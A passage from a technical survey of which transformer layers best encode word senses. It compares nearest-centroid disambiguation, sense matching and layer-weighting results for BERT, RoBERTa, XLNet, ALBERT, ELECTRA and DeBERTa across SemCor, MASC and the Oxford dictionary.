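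Everything here concerns English, largely because most of the labelled text is in English. Vial and colleagues cite a list of WordNet-labelled corpora in 17 languages. English had more than two million labelled words, Dutch nearly 300,000, Bulgarian 100,000, and every other language fewer.

### A second sweep with stricter filters

Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, removed some of these problems. They left out words with only one sense, and senses with fewer than five examples (or ten, in a second run), so that no centroid would rest on one or two sentences. They used 80% of SemCor for the centroids and 20% for the test. They then did the same with about 785,000 labelled examples from the Oxford Dictionary of English (ODE). These are their F1 scores for BERT-base cased:

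| Layer | SemCor, 5 or more | SemCor, 10 or more | ODE, 5 or more | ODE, 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.75 | 41.94 | 65.49 | 67.33 |
| 4 | 62.56 | 63.40 | 79.11 | 80.81 |
| 8 | 68.12 | 68.66 | 84.63 | 85.95 |
| 10 | 69.70 | 69.69 | 87.75 | 88.79 |
| 11 | 69.65 | 69.70 | 88.10 | 89.08 |
| 12 | 68.09 | 68.18 | 87.54 | 88.55 |

The main result holds up, since the best layer is 10 or 11 and layer 12 is worse in all four columns. Layers 10 and 11 differ by 0.05 points in the first column, which is at most 23 words and far too few to decide which layer is better. Scores rise at every layer up to the peak, without the small dips seen in BERT-large.

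Performance drops by about 1.5 points at the top of the network with SemCor and WordNet, but by only about 0.5 with the Oxford dictionary, so the last layer's weakness depends partly on the test. One possible reason is that WordNet's sense distinctions are finer. Another is that dictionary editors choose examples that make the meaning clear, which running text doesn't always do.

The older sweep is stricter in one respect, because its centroids and test words come from different corpora, whereas Teglia and colleagues took both from SemCor. Unless they kept documents whole when they split the corpus, sentences from one text could be in both the centroid data and the test data, and their shared topic would make the test easier.

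### Repeating the sweep on another model

The code for the original study is public as *bert-disambiguation*. One script builds the sense vectors and another runs the classifier. The instructions use a smaller dataset of 20 ambiguous nouns, so a sweep over SemCor and MASC needs some adaptation. The following procedure keeps the original design but changes the parts that caused the problems described above.

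1. **Get the two corpora in one format.** UFSAC has both SemCor and MASC with WordNet 3.0 senses. Keep the document boundaries, because the error calculation needs them.

2. **Fix the layer numbers.** Check whether the software returns the input embedding as the first layer, and whether it counts from the bottom or the top. An error of one would move BERT's peak to the last layer.

3. **Build the centroids.** For every layer, keep a running sum and a count for each sense. For a model the size of BERT-large, the sums for SemCor's 33,362 senses take about 3.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Storing every occurrence would take about 23. Include any special markers the model saw in training.

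4. **Choose the test words one by one.** Drop a word if its correct sense has fewer than five examples in SemCor, but keep the rest of the sentence. Score words with a single candidate separately, or leave them out. Use exactly the same words for every layer.

5. **Classify, and save each answer.** The output should be a table with one row per test word and one column per layer, holding 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Add columns for the document, the part of speech and the sense.

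6. **Add baselines.** Score the most frequent SemCor sense on the same words. Compute macro F1 too, so that common senses don't decide the result alone.

7. **Compare layers in pairs.** Use the differences on each word, grouped by document, and correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, has routines for paired and clustered data and for multiple tests.

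8. **Vary the centroids.** The standard errors above treat the centroids as fixed, but another set of labelled sentences would have given different ones. Draw SemCor's documents at random with replacement, rebuild the centroids and run the test again, several times. If the best layer keeps changing, report a range of layers instead of one.

9. **Choose the layer and score it on different texts.** Pick it on half of the MASC documents and report its score on the other half, or on the standard test set. On the standard set, report the words with a SemCor centroid separately from those that need a default or an inferred one.

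A model that reads only from left to right computes its vector for "mouse" without using the words that follow. In "The mouse needs new batteries", no layer therefore contains the information needed to identify the mouse as a device. A low score for such a model reflects this missing context as well as the arrangement of its vectors. Running BERT on the same sentences, cut off after the test word, would give a fairer comparison.

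## How the best layer differs between models

The second-to-last layer works best in most versions of BERT, but many other models do best at lower layers, some of them near the middle of the network. Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados ran the nearest-centroid test on every layer of 14 models, and the last layer was never the best. In many models, scores near the peak are so close that it matters little exactly which layer is best.

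### Fourteen models on restricted MASC

Six of the models are versions of BERT that differ in size, in whether they keep capital letters, and in whether training masked single word pieces or whole words. The other eight belong to three families. RoBERTa is trained on MLM alone, with ten times as much text as BERT. XLNet is trained to predict the words of a sentence in varying orders, without mask symbols. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it has far fewer of them. It is trained on MLM and on judging whether two passages are in the right order.

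| Model | Layers | Best layer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base cased | 12 | 11 | 72.5 |
| BERT-base uncased | 12 | 11 | 73.0 |
| BERT-large cased | 24 | 23 | 74.7 |
| BERT-large uncased | 24 | 23 | 72.9 |
| BERT-large cased, whole-word masking | 24 | 23 | 73.0 |
| BERT-large uncased, whole-word masking | 24 | 17 | 72.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 10 | 72.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 15 | 74.9 |
| XLNet-base | 12 | 10 | 70.9 |
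| XLNet-large | 24 | 8 | 72.7 |
| ALBERT-base | 12 | 8 | 68.9 |
| ALBERT-large | 24 | 10 | 70.5 |
| ALBERT-XL | 24 | 12 | 71.4 |
| ALBERT-XXL | 12 | 7 | 73.8 |

Five of the six BERT models in this sweep peak at the second-to-last layer, and no other model does. BERT-large peaks at layer 23 even when trained without capital letters or with whole-word masking, but at layer 17 when trained with both. The sweep has only one trained model of each kind, so this could be an accident of a single training run. Loureiro and colleagues had no firm explanation for such differences and suggested that even trivial run-time settings might contribute.

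The four ALBERT models are more consistent, all peaking between 42% and 67% of the way up. Because every ALBERT layer applies the same weights, the layers can differ only in how many times the network has already applied them.

### Flat peaks and a sharp drop at the end

For four of the large models, Loureiro and colleagues give the score of every layer in whole points:

| Model | Highest score | Layers within one point of it | Last two layers |
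|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large cased | 75 | 21–23 | 75, 72 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75 | 10–21 and 23 | 74, 71 |
| XLNet-large | 73 | 7–13 and 20–23 | 72, 68 |
| ALBERT-XL | 71 | 5–16 | 69, 64 |

On this test, a difference of less than about one point could be due to chance, unless a word-by-word comparison shows otherwise. BERT-large therefore has a fairly distinct peak near the top, but RoBERTa-large's true best layer could be almost any from 10 to 21. XLNet-large has two plateaus with a shallow dip between them. If layer 22 had scored a point or so higher, the peak would have been near the top of the network instead of in the lower third. For ALBERT-XL, one of the paper's tables lists layer 12 as the best and another lists layer 13, but the difference hardly matters because the scores of eight layers round to 71.

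The drop at the last layer is much clearer. It is three to five points in these four models, while no other drop between neighbouring layers exceeds one point.

On the standard test set, where many senses have only inferred centroids, the results are less uniform. The last layer scored below the second-to-last in 11 of the 14 models, matched it in uncased BERT-base, and exceeded it in XLNet-base (69.1 against 67.4) and ALBERT-base (70.6 against 69.6). Some of the layers that did best on MASC did very badly here. XLNet-large's layer 8 fell from 72.7 to 57.5 and RoBERTa-large's layer 15 from 74.9 to 66.3, but ALBERT-XXL's layer 7 rose from 73.8 to 74.8.

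The inferred centroids could cause these collapses. Each is an average of other centroids, so it tends to lie close to the direction that all vectors in the layer share. Suppose SemCor has only one sentence for the animal sense of "mouse", which makes that sense's centroid (10, 2, 5). The 10 is common to all words, and the 5 comes from the wording of that sentence. The device sense has only an inferred centroid, (10, −1, 0). A new sentence about the animal gives (10, 2, 0). Its cosine is 0.90 with the animal centroid and 0.96 with the device centroid, so the classifier wrongly picks the device. A layer with many such cases could do well when every candidate sense has examples in SemCor but badly when some have only inferred centroids.

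### ELECTRA and DeBERTa

Teglia and colleagues applied their stricter version of the centroid test to five 12-layer models, including two with a different training task, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3. In that task, a second network replaces some words in a text, and the model learns to tell the replacements from the original words. DeBERTa-v3's attention treats a word's content and its position separately, unlike ELECTRA's.

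These are the F1 scores for senses with at least five examples, using WordNet senses in SemCor and the senses of the Oxford Dictionary of English (ODE):

| Model | Best layer, SemCor | Score | Layer 12 | Best layer, ODE | Score | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base cased | 10 | 69.70 | 68.09 | 11 | 88.10 | 87.54 |
| BERT-base uncased | 10 | 69.21 | 67.92 | 11 | 88.68 | 88.60 |
| RoBERTa-base | 10 | 69.70 | 65.59 | 11 | 87.66 | 86.51 |
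| ELECTRA-base | 9 | 70.20 | 66.98 | 5 | 86.57 | 82.20 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 7 and 8 | 71.05 | 55.15 | 7 | 90.46 | 75.94 |

DeBERTa-v3 has the highest score with both dictionaries but by far the weakest last layer, which scores about 15 points below its best layer. Most of that drop is between the last two layers. On SemCor, the score falls from 68.00 at layer 11 to 55.15 at layer 12, which is lower than at layer 2. The peak stayed at layers 7 and 8 when Teglia and colleagues raised the minimum to ten examples per sense, and when they used exactly five.

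The paper places the best layers of both ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 between 5 and 8, but in its table ELECTRA's best layer on SemCor is 9. ELECTRA's scores change little in this region, and on ODE, layers 5 to 10 score within one point of each other. ELECTRA therefore differs from BERT mainly in that its scores level off at an earlier layer and drop more in the top layers.

For each of the three models in both sweeps, the best layer differs by at most one between MASC and SemCor. On MASC, it was layer 11 for both versions of BERT-base and layer 10 for RoBERTa-base. On SemCor, BERT's best layer was 10, but it beat layer 11 by at most 0.11 points. Scores on SemCor are about three points lower than on MASC, even though taking the centroids and test words from the same corpus should make the SemCor test easier. One likely reason is that Teglia and colleagues left out words with a single sense.

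All five models score much higher with ODE than with WordNet. Teglia and colleagues ruled out the number of senses per word as the cause, because it is nearly the same in the two filtered datasets (2.93 and 2.82). They also ruled out the imbalance between common and rare senses, because a gap of about 17 points remained when every sense had exactly five examples. But the number of senses does not show how close they are in meaning, so WordNet's finer distinctions may still contribute.

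Their own explanation is that ODE's example sentences separate the senses more clearly. To support it, they compared the average cosine between uses of the same sense with the average between different senses of a word. These are the results for DeBERTa-v3:

| Layer | SemCor, same sense | SemCor, different senses | ODE, same sense | ODE, different senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
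| 7 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.26 |

The SemCor figures fit the accuracy scores. The gap between same and different senses is 0.03 at layers 1 and 12 and peaks at 0.13 at layer 7. The ODE figures do not fit, because a gap of 0.57 at layer 1 should make the senses very easy to tell apart there, yet layer 1 has the lowest accuracy, 72.77. The ODE averages for different senses may contain an error, so they are weak evidence for the explanation.

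A weak last layer may not matter once further training adjusts the weights. Teglia and colleagues trained one WSD system on the full DeBERTa-v3 and another on a version that stops at layer 7. Both scored 79.5 on the standard test set, but the shorter one took about 22 hours to train instead of 38.

### Homonyms in English and Chinese

Ma and colleagues compared 21 models by measuring the angles between vectors instead of counting correct answers. They chose homonyms and had language models write ten sentences for each of the two meanings. Linguists then checked most of the English sentences and all the Chinese ones.

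Cosine is a poor measure of angle, because a fall from 1.00 to 0.99 takes about eight degrees and a fall from 0.01 to 0 takes about half a degree. Ma and colleagues therefore define the similarity of two vectors as 90 minus the angle between them in degrees. Their disambiguation score, or D-score, is:

D = (same-sense similarity − baseline) − (different-sense similarity − baseline)

Each baseline is the similarity between random words from the same sets of sentences. If two uses of "mouse" for the animal have a cosine of 0.80, the angle is 37 degrees and the similarity is 53. If an animal use and a device use have a cosine of 0.50, the similarity is 30. If the two baselines are equal, they cancel out and the D-score is 23.

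This cancelling limits the correction for anisotropy. In a layer where all vectors lie within a narrow cone, every angle is small, so the D-score is small too, but each use of a word could still be closest to the right centroid.

The table gives the best layer for some of the models, with its D-score in brackets:

| Model | Layers | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base uncased | 12 | 7 (18.5) | – |
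| BERT-large uncased | 24 | 15 (20.8) | – |
| Chinese BERT-base | 12 | – | 12 (9.6) |
| Multilingual BERT | 12 | 12 (14.7) | 12 (5.0) |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 21 (13.0) | 15 (1.0) |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 24 | 12 (25.3) | 15 (6.8) |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 48 (15.8) | 29 (2.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 6 (16.9) | 24 (6.7) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 8 (14.0) | 10 (6.9) |

Ma and colleagues concluded that no single layer is best for all models. The last layer is best in multilingual BERT, Chinese BERT and, for English, the two largest GPT-2 models. The best layer can also change with the language, as it does in Llama 3.1 8B, from layer 6 to layer 24. However, some of the Chinese peaks mean little, because GPT-2's curves are almost flat and RoBERTa hardly separates the meanings at any layer.

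The choice of words also matters. Meanings with different parts of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the action, were further apart than meanings with the same part of speech. In English, the layer where part of speech made the most difference almost always came before the layer with the best D-score.

BERT-base uncased peaks at layer 7 in this test and at layer 10 or 11 in the centroid tests. A lower layer may be enough here because unrelated meanings are easier to separate than WordNet's senses. Anisotropy, the tendency of a layer's vectors to point in similar directions, could also lower the scores of the upper layers. Ethayarajh found it especially strong at layer 11 of BERT-base, so the angles between vectors there are likely to be small.

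### Two answers from one Spanish model

The best layer can depend on the question, even for the same model and sentences. For *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024) wrote 812 pairs of short sentences around 102 ambiguous nouns. Most pairs differ in a single word. "Aceite de oliva" (olive oil) and "aceite de cocina" (cooking oil) use the same sense of "aceite", while "aceite de motor" (motor oil) uses another. Spanish speakers rated how related the two uses were from 1 to 5. The average was 4.35 for the same sense and 2.11 for different senses.

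In BETO, a Spanish BERT with 12 layers, the cosine distance at layer 6 best indicated whether two uses of a word had the same sense. Layer 12 best predicted the human ratings, explaining 36% of their variance, but layer 7 already explained 35%.

Rivière and colleagues then compared 12 models on the human ratings. In the ALBERT models, the fit to the ratings rose through the layers and then fell clearly in the last ones, while in the BERT and RoBERTa models it rose and levelled off. English models showed the same difference, though less strongly. The ALBERT pattern agrees with the middle-layer peaks of all four ALBERT models on MASC. The analysis was exploratory, and small changes to the input affected the results. For example, adding a full stop to each sentence improved the models' fit, and the RoBERTa models were particularly sensitive to this change.

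### Tests from 2026

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses a cosine-based score that falls as a word's senses move apart, so lower is better. The paper appears to number layers from 0, but we number them from 1 here. ELECTRA scores best at layer 7 (0.25) and much worse at layer 12 (0.54), which fits the decline in the centroid tests. BERT scores best at layer 12 (0.21), while layer 11 (0.36) is worse than layers 8 to 10. The centroid tests instead rank layer 11 above layer 12. The strong anisotropy of layer 11 may again explain the difference.

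Results for large left-to-right models conflict. Scott and colleagues found the meanings of a word furthest apart in the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that accuracy dipped in the middle. It partly recovered in later layers, but they did no better than the early ones. The probe had to choose among the 1,000 most frequent senses in SemCor, without a list of candidates for each word. This task is closer to sense matching than to disambiguation because it requires identifying the word as well as its sense. Their token-identity probes also did worst around the middle.

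The closest evidence for ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, comes from a test of the suffix "-er". *Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) measured how well cosine similarity separates the "-er" of "teacher" from the "-er" of "taller", on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ModernBERT-base scored 0.91 at its best layer and 0.77 at its last, and RoBERTa-large scored 0.89 and 0.66. However, the two uses of "-er" differ in grammar as well as meaning, and Rozner and Shain picked the best layer by its score on the same test. The result makes it plausible that ModernBERT's last layer is weak for word senses, but doesn't establish it.

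### Which patterns hold across models

Several models appear in more than one study, which helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the test. The table gives their best layers:

| Model | Centroids, MASC | Centroids, SemCor | Centroids, ODE | English homonyms, D-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base uncased | 11 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| BERT-large uncased | 23 | – | – | 15 |
| RoBERTa-base | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
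| RoBERTa-large | 15 | – | – | 21 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | – | 7 and 8 | 7 | 5 |

The centroid tests give very similar results, even with different texts and dictionaries, but changing the measure can move the peak by up to eight layers. Loureiro and colleagues also found that it can reverse the order of two layers. They used silhouette scores, which are high when a word's vectors lie closer to others of the same sense than to those of the nearest other sense. On 20 ambiguous words, RoBERTa-large's last layer scored 0.21 and its middle layer 0.18, although the last layer is clearly worse in the centroid test.

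The most general pattern is that the last layer does worse than an earlier one in centroid tests where every sense has real examples. This holds for all 16 English models in the two sweeps, though in uncased BERT-base the loss on ODE is only 0.08 points. Other measures sometimes favour the last layer.

Other patterns appear across a model family. DeBERTa-v3 peaks near the middle in both English tests, and so does ALBERT on MASC at all four sizes. In the centroid tests, BERT typically peaks at the second-to-last layer or just below it, but so do RoBERTa-base and XLNet-base. Training might explain some of these differences, since ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 are trained on the same task and their performance drops more than BERT's at the top layers, but the models also differ in design.

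The evidence is weakest for the peaks at layer 17 in uncased BERT-large with whole-word masking and at layer 8 in XLNet-large. Each peak comes from one model on one test, and both layers did badly on the standard test set.

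## Choosing and combining layers for different tasks

The best layer also depends on what the vectors are for. In BERT-large, layer 23 is best for disambiguation, but layer 11 is best for sense matching, which searches among all senses of all words. Combining layers improves BERT's matching considerably. It hardly changes BERT's disambiguation scores, but it prevents large losses in some other models.

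### Why matching works best at lower layers

Token identity adds little in disambiguation, because the candidates all belong to the same word. But in matching, knowing that the word is "mouse" rules out nearly all of WordNet's roughly 207,000 senses. Loureiro and colleagues add that matching depends on the similarities between different words. Disambiguation doesn't suffer if "eat" lies closer to "sleep" than to "drink", because the senses of these words are never candidates for the same word.

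A match is correct only if the closest sense belongs to the right word and is also the right sense of that word:

share matched = share with the right word × share of those with the right sense

Suppose a lower layer finds the right word 90% of the time and the right sense in 70% of those cases. It gets both right 63% of the time. An upper layer might find the right word only 70% of the time and the right sense in 75% of those cases. It is better at telling senses apart, but it gets both right only 52.5% of the time.

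With layer 23 of BERT-large, disambiguation (choosing among a word's own senses) is 73.9% accurate on the standard test set, while matching (choosing among the senses of all words) is 50.3% accurate. Every correct match is also a correct disambiguation, because a sense that is closest among all senses is also closest among the word's own. So for 23.6% of the test words, the right sense is closer than the word's other senses, but a sense of a different word is closer still, as a sense of "rat" might be for "mouse".

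On restricted MASC, all four versions of BERT-large match best at layer 11, where the original cased model scores 63.8. BERT-base does best at layer 7 (cased) or layer 5 (uncased), and the RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT models do best at layers between 4 and 9. In all 14 models, the best layer for matching is lower than the best layer for disambiguation. Loureiro and colleagues attribute this to the information about the word itself in the lower layers. Layer 0 still does badly, so identifying the word is not enough for matching.

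Another of their results supports this explanation. When they repeated the matching test with one vector for each synset instead of one for each sense of each word, BERT-large's F1 fell from 60.8 to 51.0, even though having fewer vectors to search should make the test easier. A synset's vector averages over different words with the same meaning, so the identity of the test word helps less.

In matching, the last layer sometimes outperforms the one before it. On the standard test set, BERT-large's layer 24 scores 53.9 and layer 23 scores 50.3, although layer 23 does better in disambiguation. The last layer also scores higher than the one before it in three of the other five BERT models. This would be consistent with token identity becoming more prominent again in the last layer, but many of the centroids in this test are inferred, which may affect the layers differently.

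Rizwan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their probes on Gemma, whose later layers did no better than the early ones. They think that vectors in higher layers reflect more of the meaning of the whole text and less of the individual token.

### Similarity between words in general

Some tasks need a single vector for a word, whatever sentence it appears in. Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, built such vectors from BERT-base models for six languages. For each word and layer, they averaged the vectors from up to 100 sentences. They then compared the cosines between words with human ratings of similarity, and also tested the vectors on tasks such as completing analogies and finding translations. These are their English results, as a rank correlation for similarity and the share of correct answers for analogies:

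| Layer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.503 | 0.513 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.435 | 0.361 | 0.372 | 0.390 |
| Analogies | 0.220 | 0.272 | 0.285 | 0.261 | 0.217 | 0.171 | 0.221 | 0.229 |

In every task and language with listed single-layer results, the best layer is between 1 and 5. The partial recovery after layer 9 is less general, since the similarity score in Finnish keeps falling, from 0.346 at layer 9 to 0.286 at layer 12.

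Averaging over sentences puts the upper layers at a disadvantage, however. If a layer separates the animal from the device, the average of all uses of "mouse" lies somewhere between the two and represents neither well. Chronis and Erk (2020), in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, avoided this by giving each word several vectors. They took up to 100 sentences per word from the British National Corpus, sorted the word's vectors at each layer into K clusters, and kept the centre of each cluster. The similarity of two words is then the highest cosine between any centre of one and any centre of the other:

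MaxSim(w, w′) = max over j, k of cos(πⱼ(w), πₖ(w′))

Here πⱼ(w) is the centre of word w's cluster j. In the paper's title example, "bishop" resembles "rabbi" when it means a member of the clergy and "rook" when it means a chess piece. This measure can use a different cluster for each comparison.

Suppose "mouse" has two centres, (4, 1) for the animal and (1, 4) for the device, while "rat" has a single vector (2, 1) and "keyboard" has (1, 3). Averaging the two centres gives "mouse" the vector (2.5, 2.5).

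| Compared with "mouse" | Average vector | Closest centre |
|---|---|---|
| "rat" | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| "keyboard" | 0.89 | 1.00 |

When each word had several cluster centres, the best layers for similarity moved up to layers 8 to 10. (Chronis and Erk count from 0, so their layer 7 is layer 8 here.) On the SimLex-999 ratings, the correlation peaked at 0.608 with layer 9 and five clusters. On a list of verbs, it peaked at layer 8.

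Vulić and colleagues used the same uncased English BERT-base as Chronis and Erk, so the model does not explain why the best layer differs. The two studies used different sentences and rating lists, but Chronis and Erk also compared different numbers of clusters on the same material and found that using several clusters helped most in the later layers. The later layers therefore scored low in the test by Vulić and colleagues partly because it used a single vector per word.

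Chronis and Erk also found that relatedness is captured best at a higher layer than similarity. "Rug" and "carpet" are similar because one can replace the other in a sentence, while "car" and "gasoline" are related but not similar. Layer 12 gave the best results on all four of their relatedness lists. On one list of similarity ratings, however, layer 10 scored only slightly higher than layer 12 (0.826 versus 0.825).

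### Fixed sums and learned weights

The simplest way to combine layers is to add or average a fixed set of them, such as the last four. Changing how much each of these four layers counts makes little difference in BERT-large. Loureiro and colleagues tried a plain sum and two versions that give more weight to the lower layers among the four, and all three scored 74.0 in disambiguation on the standard test set.

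The choice of which layers to average matters much more. When Vulić and colleagues gave BERT each word without a sentence, the average of six lower layers had a correlation of 0.561 with similarity ratings across languages, compared with 0.218 for the average of the top six. With sentences, the best averages of lower layers beat any individual layer, but sometimes only slightly. In English, the best average scored 0.518 on similarity, compared with 0.513 for layer 1 alone.

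The weights can also be learned. *Deep contextualized word representations* introduced a method for ELMo that researchers now call scalar mixing:

h = γ Σ sⱼ hⱼ, with sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

Here hⱼ is the word's vector at layer j. The system for a particular task learns the numbers aⱼ together with its other weights, and γ scales the result.

Differences in vector length can distort a weighted sum of layers. If a layer with weight 0.6 has vectors of length 10, and a layer with weight 0.4 has vectors of length 30, their contributions have lengths 6 and 12, so the layer with the smaller weight has more influence on the direction of the sum. The ELMo paper reports that normalizing each layer first helped in some cases.

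The results in the table do not concern word senses, but they show how much the learned weights contribute. The table compares the last layer with two mixes of layers. A penalty in training kept the weights of one mix close to equal, while the weights of the other could differ more freely.

| Task | Last layer | Nearly equal weights | Freer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a text | 84.7 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
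| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| Labelling who did what to whom | 84.1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

At least half of each gain comes from using all the layers, and the rest from adjusting their weights.

Hadiwinoto, Ng and Gan (2019), in *Improved Word Sense Disambiguation Using Pre-Trained Contextualized Word Representations*, tested learned layer weights for WSD with BERT-base. Their system computes new weights for every occurrence of a word, using the attention formula with layers in place of words. The weights can therefore differ between two occurrences of "mouse". A linear classifier, trained separately for each word, then chooses the sense.

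| Test | Last layer | Weighted layers |
|---|---|---|
| English standard sets, sentence alone | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| English standard sets, with neighbouring sentences | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| Senseval-2, selected words | 76.9 | 76.7 |
| Senseval-3, selected words | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Chinese | 89.5 | 89.5 |

Weighting the layers made almost no difference. Adding the sentences before and after helped much more, raising the last layer's score on the standard sets by a full point. Hadiwinoto and colleagues describe layer weighting as useful, but their significance tests compare each trained system with a nearest-neighbour method, not with the last layer. One likely reason weighting helped so little is that the trained classifier can already give more weight to the useful entries in the last layer's vector. The choice of layer may matter more in a cosine test, which cannot reweight those entries.

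*Distilling Monolingual and Crosslingual Word-in-Context Representations* (2024) gives indirect evidence of which layers a learned combination favours. It describes vectors for a word's meaning in context, trained from the layers of BERT-large, and compares them with each layer by cosine similarity. The vectors were most similar to the upper layers, but less similar to the very top ones. This fits the disambiguation results, although similarity to a layer doesn't measure that layer's accuracy.

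### Weights from the layer sweep

Loureiro and colleagues calculate the weights directly from the scores of a layer sweep, without any further training. If layer l has the score s_l, its weight is:

w_l = exp(s_l / t) / Σₖ exp(s_k / t)

The scores are fractions, so an F1 of 75 counts as 0.75. The number t is the temperature, which controls how strongly the weights favour the best layers. The ratio between the weights of two layers depends only on t and the difference between their scores:

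w_a / w_b = exp((s_a − s_b) / t)

In BERT-large, layer 23 scores about 0.75 in disambiguation and layer 24 about 0.72. With t = 0.005, the ratio of layer 23's weight to layer 24's is exp(0.03 / 0.005) = exp(6), or about 403, so layer 24 contributes almost nothing. With t = 0.1, the ratio is exp(0.3), or about 1.35, and both layers contribute. Using the rounded scores for all 25 layers, layers 22 and 23 together receive about 91% of the weight at t = 0.005 but only 13% at t = 0.1.

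The program multiplies each layer's vector by the layer's weight and adds the results. It does this for the labelled sentences used to build the centroids and for the word in the new sentence. Disambiguation and matching each have their own weights, chosen in separate sweeps.

The F1 scores for BERT-large on restricted MASC show that the two tasks need different temperatures:

| Layers used | Disambiguation | Matching |
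|---|---|---|
| Sum of the last four | 73.8 | 57.7 |
| Best single layer | 74.7 | 63.8 |
| Weighted, t = 0.002 | 74.7 | 63.9 |
| Weighted, t = 0.005 | 74.5 | 64.0 |
| Weighted, t = 0.01 | 74.3 | 63.9 |
| Weighted, t = 0.1 | 72.2 | 64.5 |
| Weighted, t = 1 | 70.9 | 64.5 |

At t = 1, the weights are almost equal, so the combination is close to a plain average of all the layers. This average is slightly better than the best single layer for matching, but nearly four points worse for disambiguation. Matching benefits from both the lower layers, which identify the word, and the upper layers, which reflect its context. For disambiguation, the lower layers mostly dilute the information from the better ones.

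Loureiro and colleagues recommend t = 0.005 for disambiguation and t = 0.1 for matching. Although 0.002 did slightly better than 0.005 on MASC, they chose 0.005 because less extreme weights are less likely to overfit one validation set. For other tasks, they suggest using the disambiguation weights to compare senses of the same word and the matching weights to compare different words.

### What the weights improve

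Loureiro and colleagues then built a complete system for the standard test set and compared the weights with the sum of the last four layers. For matching, they report precision at 5, the share of test words for which the right sense is among the five closest.

| Model | WSD, last four | WSD, weighted | Matching, last four | Matching, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 75.2 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 86.7 |
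| XLNet-large | 56.4 | 74.1 | 65.9 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.8 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 86.9 |
| ALBERT-XXL | 73.8 | 75.5 | 74.3 | 87.6 |

In BERT-large, weighting the layers improves matching by 12.1 points but leaves disambiguation unchanged. Weights chosen for one task work poorly for the other. BERT-large scores only 73.6 in matching with the disambiguation weights, and 72.9 in disambiguation with the matching weights. Swapping the weights changes both the temperature and the sweep used to derive them, so this comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

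When only the closest sense counts, BERT-large matches 60.8% of the words to the right sense. For about another quarter, the right sense is among the five closest but not first.

XLNet-large's gain of 17.7 points in disambiguation is partly due to an unusually poor starting point, since its last four layers scored 56.4 in the complete system. That system supplements SemCor with automatically labelled Wikipedia sentences for words that have only one sense, and with WordNet's definitions, which it runs through the model and averages into the sense vectors. With SemCor and inferred centroids alone, the last four layers scored 65.7 and layer 23 scored 70.4. The weighted sum scored 73.8, so its advantage over a sensible single layer was 3.4 points.

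The extra sentences matter as much for BERT-large's matching as the weights do. Without them, the weighted version scores 76.3 instead of 86.7. They raise the share of WordNet's senses with real examples from 16.1% to 56.7%. They improve BERT-large's disambiguation by only 0.2 points, because they add examples for words with one sense, which never need disambiguation. In matching, however, the senses of these words are candidates alongside all the others, and they are often hard to tell apart when their vectors are inferred rather than built from examples.

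The disambiguation weights do not help in every task. In the Word-in-Context test, where a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, RoBERTa-large was 72.1% accurate with its last four layers and 68.8% accurate with the weights. BERT-large was 71.8% accurate with either.

### When the best validation layer fails

Some of the layers that do best on restricted MASC do badly on the standard test set, where many senses have only inferred centroids. The table adds the disambiguation scores of the weighted sum with t = 0.005:

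| Model | Layer | MASC | Standard test, same layer | Standard test, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet-large | 8 | 72.7 | 57.5 | 73.8 |
| XLNet-base | 10 | 70.9 | 55.4 | 72.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 15 | 74.9 | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| BERT-large uncased, whole-word masking | 17 | 72.7 | 65.4 | 73.1 |
| BERT-large cased | 23 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| ALBERT-XXL | 7 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 75.1 |

Loureiro and colleagues do not explain why the single layers fail. The cause must lie either in how particular layers combine with the inferred centroids or in how the researchers ran the single-layer tests. The weighted sums do well on the same words and also use inferred centroids, so neither more difficult texts nor the centroids alone can explain the failures.

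The matching scores make the failures even harder to explain. In matching, the best MASC layer of each of the 14 models loses between 3.9 and 6.7 points on the standard test, and none collapses. XLNet-large's layer 7 scores 59.0 in matching, so it must score at least 59.0 in disambiguation, because every correct match is also a correct disambiguation. Layer 8 scores only 57.5 in disambiguation, even though it beats layer 7 by about a point in disambiguation on MASC.

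The RoBERTa-large results are also puzzling. At t = 0.002, most of the weight falls on layers 14 to 18, and this mix scores 74.7, while layer 15 alone scores 66.3. Residual connections make the vectors of neighbouring layers similar, so mixing a few of them would not normally add eight points. The single-layer scores may contain an error. Repeating the test and recording results separately for words with real and inferred centroids would help to check this.

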